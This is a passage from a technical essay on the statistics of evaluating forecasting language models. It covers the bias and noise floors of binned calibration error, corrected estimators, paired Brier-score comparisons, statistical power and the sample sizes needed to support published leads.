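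The floor matters less for Turtel and colleagues' results. With 1,265 questions and ten bins, it is about 0.03, and the calibration errors of both the trained model (0.062) and o1 (0.093) are clearly above that. Afifi and colleagues used 265 questions, which gives a floor of about 0.07, compared with their trained model's error of 0.128.

Anyone who has the forecasts can simulate the floor instead of approximating it, by repeatedly drawing each outcome at random from its stated probability and computing the calibration error with the same bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to correcting the confidence of a model called Laya, does this 300 times for each of four types of question. It calls a type miscalibrated only if the measured error exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated errors. Two of the four types did not exceed that threshold. A third,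 with 681 questions, barely did, with an error of 0.054 against a chance level of 0.052.

### Small errors grow the most

This bias inflates small calibration errors much more than large ones, so it often makes the model a paper promotes look worse calibrated than it is.

Suppose that a bin has a true gap of size $e$ and that its observed gap has a standard error of $s=\sigma/\sqrt{n_b}$. The average absolute gap is then the mean of what statisticians call a folded normal distribution, a bell curve whose negative half has been folded over onto the positive side:

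$$E\left|\text{gap}\right| = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/2s^2} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{e}{s}\right)-1\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the true gap is zero, only the noise floor remains. When the true gap is several standard errors wide, almost none of the bell curve crosses zero, so taking the absolute value changes very little and the bias almost disappears. The table gives the results for $\sigma = 0.45$, assuming the same true gap in every bin.

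| True gap | Average measured gap, 25 forecasts per bin | Average measured gap, 126 forecasts per bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 0.02 | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

The middle column is for a test of about 250 questions in ten bins, and the right-hand column is for a test about the size of Turtel and colleagues'. On the smaller test, a model with true gaps of 0.02 scores about 0.07 and a model with true gaps of 0.10 scores about 0.11. The scores differ by a factor of only 1.5, although the true gaps differ by a factor of five.

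The same compression appears in medical data. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) used records of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted one model of the risk of death to 8,830 patients and a second, which they expected to be poorly calibrated, to only 500 of those. They then tested both models on samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000 patients and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. They measured the average distance between a smoothed calibration curve and perfect calibration, an unbinned counterpart of the binned calibration error.

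| Patients in the test | Model fitted to 500 | Model fitted to 8,830 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0194 | 0.0130 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.0170 | 0.0071 | 2.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.0164 | 0.0048 | 3.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.0159 | 0.0044 | 3.6 |

Neither model changed between the rows. With 500 test patients, the better model's calibration error of 0.0130 was almost entirely noise, since a perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 0.0120.

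Sadatsafavi and colleagues correct the bias by inverting the formula. The version that removed the most bias shrinks all the observed gaps by a single factor, chosen so that gaps of the shrunken size would on average produce the observed error. If the observed error is below the noise floor, no such factor exists and the corrected error is zero.

We can apply this correction roughly to published averages if we assume that each model's gap is the same size in every bin and that $\sigma$ is 0.45 for both models. With ten bins, Foresight-32B's error on the live test drops from 0.060 to zero, while GPT-5's falls only from 0.161 to 0.158. With five bins, Foresight-32B's corrected error is about 0.04 and GPT-5's stays at 0.161. The reported lead of about 0.10 grows to about 0.16 with ten bins or 0.12 with five, so on this point the company's calibration figures, if anything, understate its model's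 advantage.

The correction removes the systematic part of the error but not the luck. In simulations with 250 to 4,000 test cases and 1,000 repetitions of each set-up, it cut the average score of truly calibrated models from 0.0245 to 0.0083. For miscalibrated models it reduced the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024, but the typical distance between estimate and truth hardly changed, going from 0.0127 to 0.0124. (These figures are for one common method of smoothing the curve. With another, the typical distance grew by 10%.)

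The noise floor can also differ between two models that answered the same questions, and the bias can then favour either one. The floor depends on how a model's forecasts fill the bins. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) makes the same point about a quite different kind of predictor. With 251 questions and ten bins of equal width, a model that spreads its forecasts evenly from 0% to 100% has a floor of about 0.06. A model that keeps its forecasts between 40% and 60% fills only two bins and has a floor of about 0.035. If both are perfectly calibrated, the second will usually look better, although its forecasts contain much less information. This matters for fine-tuned models because training on a squared-error reward tends to pull overconfident forecasts towards the middle.

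Missing forecasts also raise the floor. Afifi and colleagues' untrained model produced forecasts for only 79% of the questions, which alone raises its floor by about an eighth.

### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Binning can also understate calibration error. Suppose a bin runs from 40% to 60%. Half of its forecasts are 42%, and those events happen 47% of the time. The other half are 58%, and those events happen 53% of the time. The forecaster is overconfident by 5 points on every question, but the mean forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the bin's gap is zero.

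This example is ordinary. An overconfident forecaster's low forecasts are too low and its high ones too high, so the errors change sign somewhere, and a bin that straddles that point hides some of them because they cancel. When the sign changes at 50%, this happens in the middle bin of five equal-width bins, but ten equal-width bins avoid it because they have an edge at 50%.

Hartline and colleagues proved that averaging forecasts never increases the calibration error, and binning averages the forecasts in each bin. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a one-line proof for the binned case. With unlimited data, binned calibration error would therefore never exceed the true error and would often be lower.

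How far binned calibration error falls short of the true error depends on how quickly the errors change sign. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) constructs a forecaster whose errors are all the same size but alternate between too high and too low as its forecasts increase. With an error of 20 percentage points and 25 full cycles, the true average squared error is 0.04. Ten bins would register at most 0.016 of that, even with unlimited data. Real models probably don't behave like this, since most causes of miscalibration push neighbouring forecasts the same way, but a test with few bins could not reveal it if they did.

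So finite data push the measured error up and binning pushes it down. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the two effects separately. With $B$ bins of equal width and $n$ questions, binning lowers the measured error by at most $(1+L)/B$, where $L$ limits how steeply the true frequency can change as the forecast changes. Finite data distort it by at most $\sqrt{2B\ln 2/n}$. More bins reduce the first bound and increase the second. Their sum is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of questions, so a test eight times as large should have twice as many bins.

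Even then, the bound on the total error shrinks only with the cube root of $n$, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. The bounds are also loose in practice. For 251 questions in ten bins, the formula for finite data bounds the distortion at 0.24, more than three times the noise floor. The bounds show how the number of bins should grow with $n$ but are little help in choosing that number for a given test.

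A reported calibration error can therefore be higher or lower than the true one. It is usually too high for a well-calibrated model tested on a few hundred questions, because the upward bias outweighs the cancellation within bins. It can be too low when the test has many thousands of questions but few bins.

### Which bins, and what happens when forecasts pile up

The most common choice in machine learning is 15 bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues tested it against bins holding equal numbers of forecasts. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real model, so they built synthetic ones. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers, fitted smooth curves to the distribution of each one's confidence and to its accuracy at each level of confidence, and calculated the true error from those curves. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves and compared each binned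 estimate with the true error. They measured calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the average absolute gap, so the sizes of their errors do not carry over directly to the usual ECE.

Bins with equal numbers of forecasts gave less bias than bins of equal width for every binned estimator tested. The classifiers were confident about most images, so equal-width binning put nearly all of them in the top bin and few in the others. A bin with three forecasts has little weight, but its contribution is almost all noise.

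Language models that write out their confidence pose a harder problem, because they mostly use a few round values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right.

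Neither way of binning handles such heaps well. Qwen3-235B gave a confidence of 95 in 51% of its answers, and ten bins of equal size would have to divide those answers arbitrarily among at least six bins. This division can only raise the measured error, because it separates chance gaps between confidence and accuracy that would otherwise have cancelled. Equal-width bins keep the answers together, but a heap can fall on the border between two bins. The two Llama 4 models most often gave a confidence of 90, which lies on the border between two of the ten standard bins. Whether those answers share a bin with 85 or with 95 depends on a coding convention that no paper mentions.

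Heaping also changes the noise floor. On 250 questions with a $\sigma$ of 0.4, a model that used three values equally often would have a floor of about 0.035, while a model whose forecasts filled ten equal bins would have a floor of about 0.064. This bias works against a fine-tune that has learned to give finely graded probabilities if its rival still answers in round numbers. A sensible remedy is to give each common value its own bin and pool the rare ones, which keeps identical forecasts together and prevents errors at different common values from canceling out.

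The choice of bins matters less when the error is large. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the confidence of two open models on questions in many languages and calculated calibration error with different numbers of bins. Between 10 and 25 bins, the error on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for LLaMA-3, and between 26.8% and 28.3% for Aya. An error of 23% is far above any plausible noise floor, and only a strange pattern of mistakes would cancel much of it. The choice matters more for successful fine-tunes, which have low errors, because moving from five bins to ten can add two percentage points to a well-calibrated model's measured calibration error.

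### Why the usual bootstrap interval is off-centre

Researchers can use the bootstrap, a standard method, to put an interval around the calibration error. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recalculate the error, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The bootstrap works well for an ordinary average, but it counts the noise in binned calibration error twice. It resamples from the observed data as if they were the whole population, so a chance gap of 7 points in some bin becomes a real gap of 7 points in that population. Resampling then adds fresh noise of about the same size. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the variance of each gap doubles, and the average absolute gap grows by a factor of √2.

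On 251 questions with ten bins and a $\sigma$ of 0.45, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a true error of zero but scores 0.072 on average. Its bootstrap scores average about 0.10, and a typical 95% interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.14. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that such an interval can never include zero, however good the forecaster, because every bootstrap score is an average of absolute values. They suggest correcting the bias inside each bootstrap round, which allows some scores to be exactly zero, but they leave the accuracy of the resulting intervals to later work.

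The choice of confidence interval can change whether a model appears miscalibrated, as Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) show in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*. For a published model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data, they estimated a root-mean-square calibration error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated, but their own interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, which is compatible with perfect calibration. They also tested both methods on 1,000 simulated test sets of 100 cases at each of many levels of true error. When the true error was small, the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time, while their own intervals had roughly the right coverage.

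Error bars on a calibration plot therefore don't rule out the noise floor as the source of the measured error. A perfectly calibrated model can have a measured calibration error of 7%, with a bootstrap interval that excludes zero.

### Corrected estimators and their limits

The noise-floor formula needs only the number of questions, the number of bins and a guess at $\sigma$, so a reader can apply it to a published table. The better estimators all need the individual forecasts and outcomes.

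The oldest of them gives up the absolute value and measures the squared gap. Squaring makes the bias easy to calculate, because the expected squared gap in a bin is simply the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2/n_b$. An estimate of that variance can be subtracted:

$$\widehat{\text{CE}^2} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2 - \frac{s_b^2}{n_b}\right]$$

Here $s_b^2$ is the sample variance of the individual errors $y_i-p_i$ in the bin, and the second term in the brackets is the correction. With 25 forecasts in each bin and a $\sigma$ of 0.45, the correction averages 0.0081. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's uncorrected squared gap also averages 0.0081, so the corrected estimate averages zero.

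Sun and colleagues write the same estimator in a way that explains why it works. They multiply the error of each forecast by the error of every other forecast in its bin and average the products. The noise in two separate outcomes is independent, so it averages out of the products. Only the square of a forecast's own error carries the bias, and the estimator leaves those squares out. (The calibration term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score does include them, so it has the same upward bias, about $B\sigma^2/n$.)

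The corrected estimate can be negative, and taking its square root to get back to percentage points reintroduces some bias. It still doesn't account for gaps that cancel within a bin. It also isn't comparable with the absolute errors that most papers report, because squaring gives a few large gaps more weight than many small ones.

The estimate's great advantage is that it has a usable confidence interval, which Sun and colleagues derived. As the test size $n$ grows, the estimate's fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for a miscalibrated model, but much faster for a calibrated one. The interval allows for both cases and includes zero whenever the estimate is small enough to be noise. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of an image classifier, each made with a different method for improving calibration. The root-mean-square calibration errors were 5.2% (interval 4.3% to 6.0%)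 and 7.7% (interval 6.8% to 8.4%). Intervals that narrow required a standard test set of 10,000 images. The theory also assumes that forecasts spread over the whole range, with a growing number in every bin, and a model that answers 90, 95 or 100 most of the time doesn't satisfy that assumption.

Roelofs and colleagues address the choice of bins instead. Their monotone sweep starts with two bins of equal size and adds more until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins before that happened. They reason that a reasonable model's accuracy shouldn't drop as its confidence rises, so a drop probably means the bins have become too small and are picking up noise.

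In the synthetic tests based on real classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about 31% smaller than that of the corrected squared estimator. But when the synthetic models were perfectly calibrated, the corrected estimator did better. This is a problem for the comparisons here, because a successfully fine-tuned model is close to perfectly calibrated and its rival may not be. The sweep also assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which one might want to check. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) nevertheless uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements.

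Smoothed ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed, avoids arbitrary bin edges by averaging the errors of nearby forecasts, with weights that fade with distance. It sets the width of the averaging automatically. But it measures the size of the error after smoothing, so opposite errors at neighbouring probabilities can still cancel, and the same noisy outcomes still determine both the curve and the error estimate.

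Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid that reuse of the data. They divide the test set into five parts and use four of them to learn a recalibration map $\hat g$, which turns each stated probability into a corrected one. On the remaining part they use only the direction of the correction. If the map would raise a forecast, they count the outcome minus the forecast, and if it would lower the forecast, they count the forecast minus the outcome:

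$$\widehat{\text{CE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big(\hat g(p_i)-p_i\big)\,(y_i-p_i)$$

The procedure holds out each part in turn. On average, a forecast contributes its true gap if the map has the direction right, and minus that gap if the map has it wrong. Noise in the map can therefore only lower the expected estimate, so the estimator's average never exceeds the true error, whereas the usual bias is upward.

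To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues used 176 classifiers for yes-or-no outcomes, eight for each of 22 datasets, with test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases. They fitted a calibration curve to each classifier on separate data, treated that curve as the truth, and drew three new sets of outcomes from it. Most methods that learn the correction and measure the error on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of these draws. V-ECE and its variants did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE's typical estimate was 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error, because estimating squared error requires the size of each correction as well as its direction.

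Two other results from this benchmark weaken the case for switching. For the absolute error, the plain binned estimate with 15 equal-sized bins was statistically tied with V-ECE, while smoothed ECE was significantly less accurate than V-ECE. Berta and colleagues also tested how well the estimators ranked the eight models for each dataset, and on this error the biased estimators that reuse the data did better than V-ECE. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another is a claim about ranking, so the familiar measure with equal-sized bins is a defensible choice for tests of a thousand questions or more. The benchmark did not cover tests of 250 questions. The recalibration map would then have only 200 outcomes to learn from, and a low V-ECE could simply mean that it had learned too little.

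The estimator that Chatterjee and Barber propose, rankECE, is the simplest of the recent ones. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, multiply each error by the error of the next forecast in line, and average the products:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(y_{(i)}-p_{(i)}\big)\big(y_{(i+1)}-p_{(i+1)}\big)$$

Neighbouring forecasts are nearly equal, so if one is too high the other probably is too, and the product is positive on average. The noise in the two outcomes is independent and averages out, as it does in the corrected squared estimator. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and its maximum shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In the 25-cycle example, rankECE would average at least 0.037 on a test of 10,000 forecasts, compared with a true value of 0.04 and at most 0.016 from ten bins. With only a few hundred forecasts, this lower bound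 is too low to be useful for an error that swings up and down so rapidly.

They compared rankECE with ordinary binned estimates of the squared error, which had no bias correction, in simulations and on four pretrained models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. For the reviews, they drew samples of 100 to 10,000 from a pool of 50,000 and repeated each draw 100 times. rankECE stayed closest to the full-pool value for all four models. A fixed ten bins worked for two models and gave inconsistent results for the other two. Putting 20 cases in each bin, so that the number of bins grew with the sample, left an upward bias that did not disappear as the sample grew.

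However, avoiding bins makes miscalibration harder to detect on a small test. The standard deviation of rankECE for a calibrated forecaster is about $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$, or 0.013 for 251 questions. At the usual 5% level, the rankECE test for miscalibration would then require a result of about 0.021, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 14 percentage points. The corrected squared estimator with $B = 10$ bins has a standard deviation of only about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2B}/n$, and its threshold is about 8 points. Pooling 25 forecasts in a bin averages out much more noise than pairing neighbours does, provided that the errors within the bin have the same sign. The basic form of rankECE also assumes that no two forecasts are equal, so stated confidences that are mostly 95 or 100 need Chatterjee and Barber's extended version, which handles ties.

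Any estimator of squared calibration error, however refined, has to assume that events with similar forecasts have similar frequencies, since otherwise every forecast would need its own experiment. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that, for any estimator and any number of questions, some pattern of outcomes makes the estimator's average badly wrong. For a forecaster whose probabilities include a range around 50%, that average is off by at least 0.125 in the worst case.

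Even under favorable assumptions, small test sets can miss substantial miscalibration. Roelofs and colleagues simulated forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, with outcomes that departed from them along a smooth curve, and allowed a 5% rate of false alarms. Their sweep missed fewer cases of miscalibration than the standard measure with equal-width bins, particularly with fewer than 10,000 forecasts. But neither measure could reliably detect a root-mean-square error below 10 percentage points with fewer than 500 forecasts, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000.

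## Sample size: which differences a test of a few hundred questions can detect

Measuring one model's calibration error to within two percentage points takes thousands of forecasts. Telling which of two models forecasts better can take far fewer if both answered the same questions, because chance then affects their scores in much the same way. A surprise election result worsens the score of every model that thought it unlikely, and most of that effect cancels when we subtract one model's score from the other's.

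### Pairing the forecasts

For each question, take the first model's squared error minus the second's. The average of these differences is the gap between the two Brier scores. If their standard deviation is $s$ and the $n$ questions are independent, the gap has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

A lead of at least 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the paired differences between two models' scores whenever both have answered the same questions.

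Turtel and colleagues do not give $s$, but readers can infer it from their significance tests on 1,265 questions. Their seven-run ensemble beat o1 by 0.011 (0.012 going by the rounded scores), which was significant at the 5% level. A second fine-tune, trained with a modified form of GRPO, beat o1 by 0.010, which was not. If $s$ was the same for both comparisons, it was between 0.18 and 0.20. The untrained model did worse than o1 by 0.013, which was significant at the 1% level and so requires an $s$ of about 0.18 or less. The calculations below assume 0.2, which is slightly pessimistic for this test and may be wrong for others.

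The value of $s$ depends mainly on how much the two models disagree. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the formula for a single event. If the event has probability $q$ and the two forecasts are $a$ and $b$, the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of

$$2\,|a-b|\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

For an even-odds event this is simply $|a-b|$, so an $s$ of 0.2 corresponds to forecasts that are typically about 20 points apart.

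Forecasts stay much closer to the market price when the model can see it. In their live test, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave five frontier models about 350 Polymarket questions with market data and web search. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was better than the market's by 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036, which implies an $s$ of only 0.07. The two scores had separate standard errors of about 0.010, so an unpaired comparison would have had a standard error of 0.014, four times as large. Even with pairing, none of the top three models had a significant lead over the market.

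### The published leads in standard errors

Foresight-32B's closest rival in its live test was o3. Lightning Rod Labs' model card, *Foresight-32B*, reports Brier scores of 0.199 for Foresight-32B and 0.205 for o3, and calibration errors of 6.0% and 7.8%, respectively. The table uses an $s$ of 0.2 for this and other published leads.

| Comparison | Questions | Lead in Brier score | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
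|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues' ensemble over o1 | 1,265 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 2.0 |
| Foresight-32B over o3 | 251 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.5 |
| Polymarket price over Foresight-32B | 251 | 0.029 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| Foresight-32B over its untrained version | 251 | 0.054 | 0.013 | 4.3 |
| Afifi and colleagues' model over Claude Opus 4.5 | 265 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.2 |
| The same, undecided questions only | 104 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.4 |
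| Afifi and colleagues' model over the weakest frontier model | 265 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 2.6 |

Foresight-32B's improvement from training is well beyond chance, but its lead over o3 is not. The 1.8-point gap between their calibration errors doesn't distinguish the two models either, because it is about the size of the random scatter in a single calibration error on this test, and both errors are close to the noise floor.

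The lead that Afifi and colleagues report over Opus 4.5 is a sixth of a standard error. If the two models were equal, one of them would lead by at least that much in 87% of tests of this size. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.022 behind Opus 4.5 to 0.026 ahead. The true interval may well be wider, because these models make extreme forecasts, which can be far apart when they disagree.

This uncertainty also affects the weaker claim that the small model is as good as Opus 4.5 at a twentieth of the cost. Some buyers would care about a deficit of 0.02, which a test of 265 questions can't rule out. Showing that two models are equal to within a narrow margin takes as many questions as showing that they differ by that margin.

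Afifi and colleagues also find that their model's lead widens on questions the market had not decided. Their scores imply that the two models were nearly level on the other 161 questions, at about 0.241 and 0.240. The lead therefore differs between the two groups of questions by about 0.008, but this difference has a standard error of 0.025.

### Power, and why significant leads are too large

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a lead of a given size. To detect a true lead of $\delta$ with 80% power at the 5% level, a test needs

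$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{0.31}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where the last step assumes that $s$ is 0.2. A lead of 0.01 then takes about 3,100 questions, and a lead of 0.002 about 78,500. The second number is twenty times the roughly 3,900 usable numerical questions that Mantic found on three platforms for the whole of 2026.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate lower requirements of 1,392 questions for a lead of 0.01 and 348 for 0.02. They assume the two models' forecasts are 15 points apart and test for a lead in one direction only. The required number grows with the square of $s$, so comparing two models that mostly agree takes far fewer questions. With the $s$ of 0.07 from their live test, detecting a lead of 0.01 would take fewer than 400 questions.

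A weak test also distorts the leads it detects. On 265 questions, a lead must reach 0.024 to be significant. If the true lead is 0.01, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 2.4. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio and also calculate how often a significant result points the wrong way. The table applies their method to a test of 265 questions.

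| True lead | Power | Average size of a significant lead | Significant results that favour the worse model | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5% | 0.029 | 32% | 78,500 |
| 0.010 | 13% | 0.030 | 2% | 3,100 |
| 0.020 | 37% | 0.033 | under 0.1% | 785 |
| 0.035 | 81% | 0.039 | under 0.1% | 256 |

In tests of this size, the significant leads average about 0.03 whether the true lead is 0.002 or 0.02, so someone who reads only the significant results can hardly tell a tiny true lead from one ten times larger.

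Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents had a girl as their first child, compared with 48% of the others. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research suggested any true difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would overstate its size eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

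The calculation depends on a guess at the true effect, which has to come from outside the study. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman writes that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, contrasts that remark with the much firmer advice to other researchers in Gelman and Carlin's paper. But some papers on fine-tuned models do report significance, and the calculation applies to them.

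The lead over o1 that Turtel and colleagues measured was only just statistically significant. If the true lead is the 0.011 they measured, a repeat with 1,265 new questions would find a significant lead only about half the time. If the true lead is half as large, the chance falls to about one in six.

### When overconfidence wins

Compared with a calibrated forecast, an overconfident one scores slightly higher on ordinary outcomes and much lower on rare surprising ones, so chance affects their scores differently. In Mantic's simulation, from Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), the overconfident forecast had the higher log score 60% of the time but averaged 1.16 nats lower than the calibrated one (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). This means the calibrated forecast gave the actual outcomes about 3.2 times as much probability, measured by the geometric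 mean.

The Brier score behaves similarly, though its losses are bounded. Suppose every event in a test has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 90% while another always says 100%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever fewer than 5% of the events fail to happen. This occurs in 35% of tests with 10 questions, 11% with 50 and 2% with 100. Counting which forecaster did better on each question is even worse, because the overconfident one wins about 90% of the questions however long the test is.

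A short test can also miss random errors in a forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a simulated tournament of 50 questions in which a forecaster with noisy probabilities beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

These accidents can lower a fine-tuned model's score as well as raise it. A model that has learned to avoid extreme forecasts will sometimes score worse than an overconfident frontier model on a small test because few surprising events happened that month.

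### Choosing after the results are in

The 5% level applies to one comparison chosen in advance. With eight independent comparisons between equal models, the chance of at least one significant difference is 34%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

Turtel and colleagues compared two of their final fine-tunes with o1. With this correction, each lead would have to be significant at the 2.5% level, which means exceeding 2.24 standard errors. For an $s$ between 0.18 and 0.20, that is a lead of 0.0113 to 0.0126, so their lead of 0.011 falls just short. Before scaling up, they had also compared several training algorithms on the same 1,265 questions, and they based the headline model on ReMax, which scored best. This gives the headline model a further small advantage, because the best score in a comparison is usually partly luck.

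The same thing happens when developers save many checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training) and report the one with the best test score. If ten equally good checkpoints have scores that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.006, the best score will beat their shared true score by about 0.009 on average, more than four times the lead over Opus 4.5. Developers can avoid this by using separate questions to choose the checkpoint.

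The choice of measure can also change which model scores better. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V4* reports that the company's new model has a better Brier score than its predecessor V3 (0.1633 against 0.1711) but a worse calibration error (0.0645 against 0.0565). On these figures, the company can call V4 more accurate than V3 but not better calibrated.

Dividing the questions into subsets adds more comparisons to choose from. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* reports the leading model in each of eight categories, and a question could belong to more than one. If the 251 questions were spread evenly without overlap, each category would have about 31, and a lead within it would have a standard error of 0.036, six times Foresight-32B's overall lead over o3. Afifi and colleagues did better by declaring their subset in advance, so they couldn't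 search for a flattering one, but its 104 questions are still too few.

### Questions that share their luck

The formula $s/\sqrt n$ assumes that the questions are independent. Prediction markets often list several questions about the same election or press conference, and one fall in the price of bitcoin can settle a dozen questions. Foresight-32B made all its live forecasts on one day, and they covered the following month, so one piece of news could affect many of the 251 outcomes.

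If questions come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the variance of the average is multiplied by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose that 265 questions come in groups of five and that the differences between two models' scores have a correlation of 0.25 within each group. The design effect is 2, so the test is about as precise as one with 133 independent questions. When comparing two models, $\rho$ is the correlation of these differences, which may be lower than that of the scores themselves because pairing removes the luck that the models share.

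*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, this rose to 9.2 points, but the usual 95% interval stayed just as narrow, so it contained the true accuracy only about half the time. Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike than problems from the same template. Even so, a set of 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

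Clustered standard errors correct for correlation between questions in the same group by adding up the products of their errors. Miller compared them with ordinary standard errors on two reading tests. They were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Researchers can also resample whole groups of questions, but this works badly with only a few groups. In Qiu's test with two repositories, intervals made this way contained the true value 53% of the time.

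Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so seven runs on 1,265 questions do not give 8,855 independent observations. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles repeated answers, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple testing.

### Runs, seeds and small-sample intervals

A language model usually gives different answers when run with a different random seed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on mathematics tests. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 5 to 15 percentage points, and it was largest on tests of 30 and 40 problems.

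Training has a random seed too, and a second training run on the same data produces a somewhat different model. If the Brier scores of such models have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and a researcher averages over $r$ training runs, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{r}}$$

Adding questions does not reduce the second term. Suppose, for illustration, that $\tau$ is a modest 0.005. With one training run and 3,100 questions, including this term reduces a lead of 0.01 from 2.8 standard errors to 1.6. With five training runs, the lead is 2.4 standard errors.

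Whether this term belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. A buyer of Foresight-32B wants to know how that particular model performs, so other training runs are irrelevant. But Turtel et al. and Afifi et al. also recommend a training method, and one good run is weak evidence that the method works.

The 1.96 comes from assuming that the average difference follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this assumption on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, each marked right or wrong. At 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests. When a model gets every question right, the standard interval has zero width. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, and paired comparisons had similar problems. For small tests, Bowyer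 and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad prior distribution over each model's accuracy.

This is a minor problem for the forecasting comparisons. With 250 questions, a slight shortfall in coverage matters less than a standard error that is half its proper size because it ignores groups. The log score needs more care because a few surprising outcomes can dominate the average, as they did in Mantic's simulation.

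### How a small lead can become credible

Better design can partly make up for having few questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

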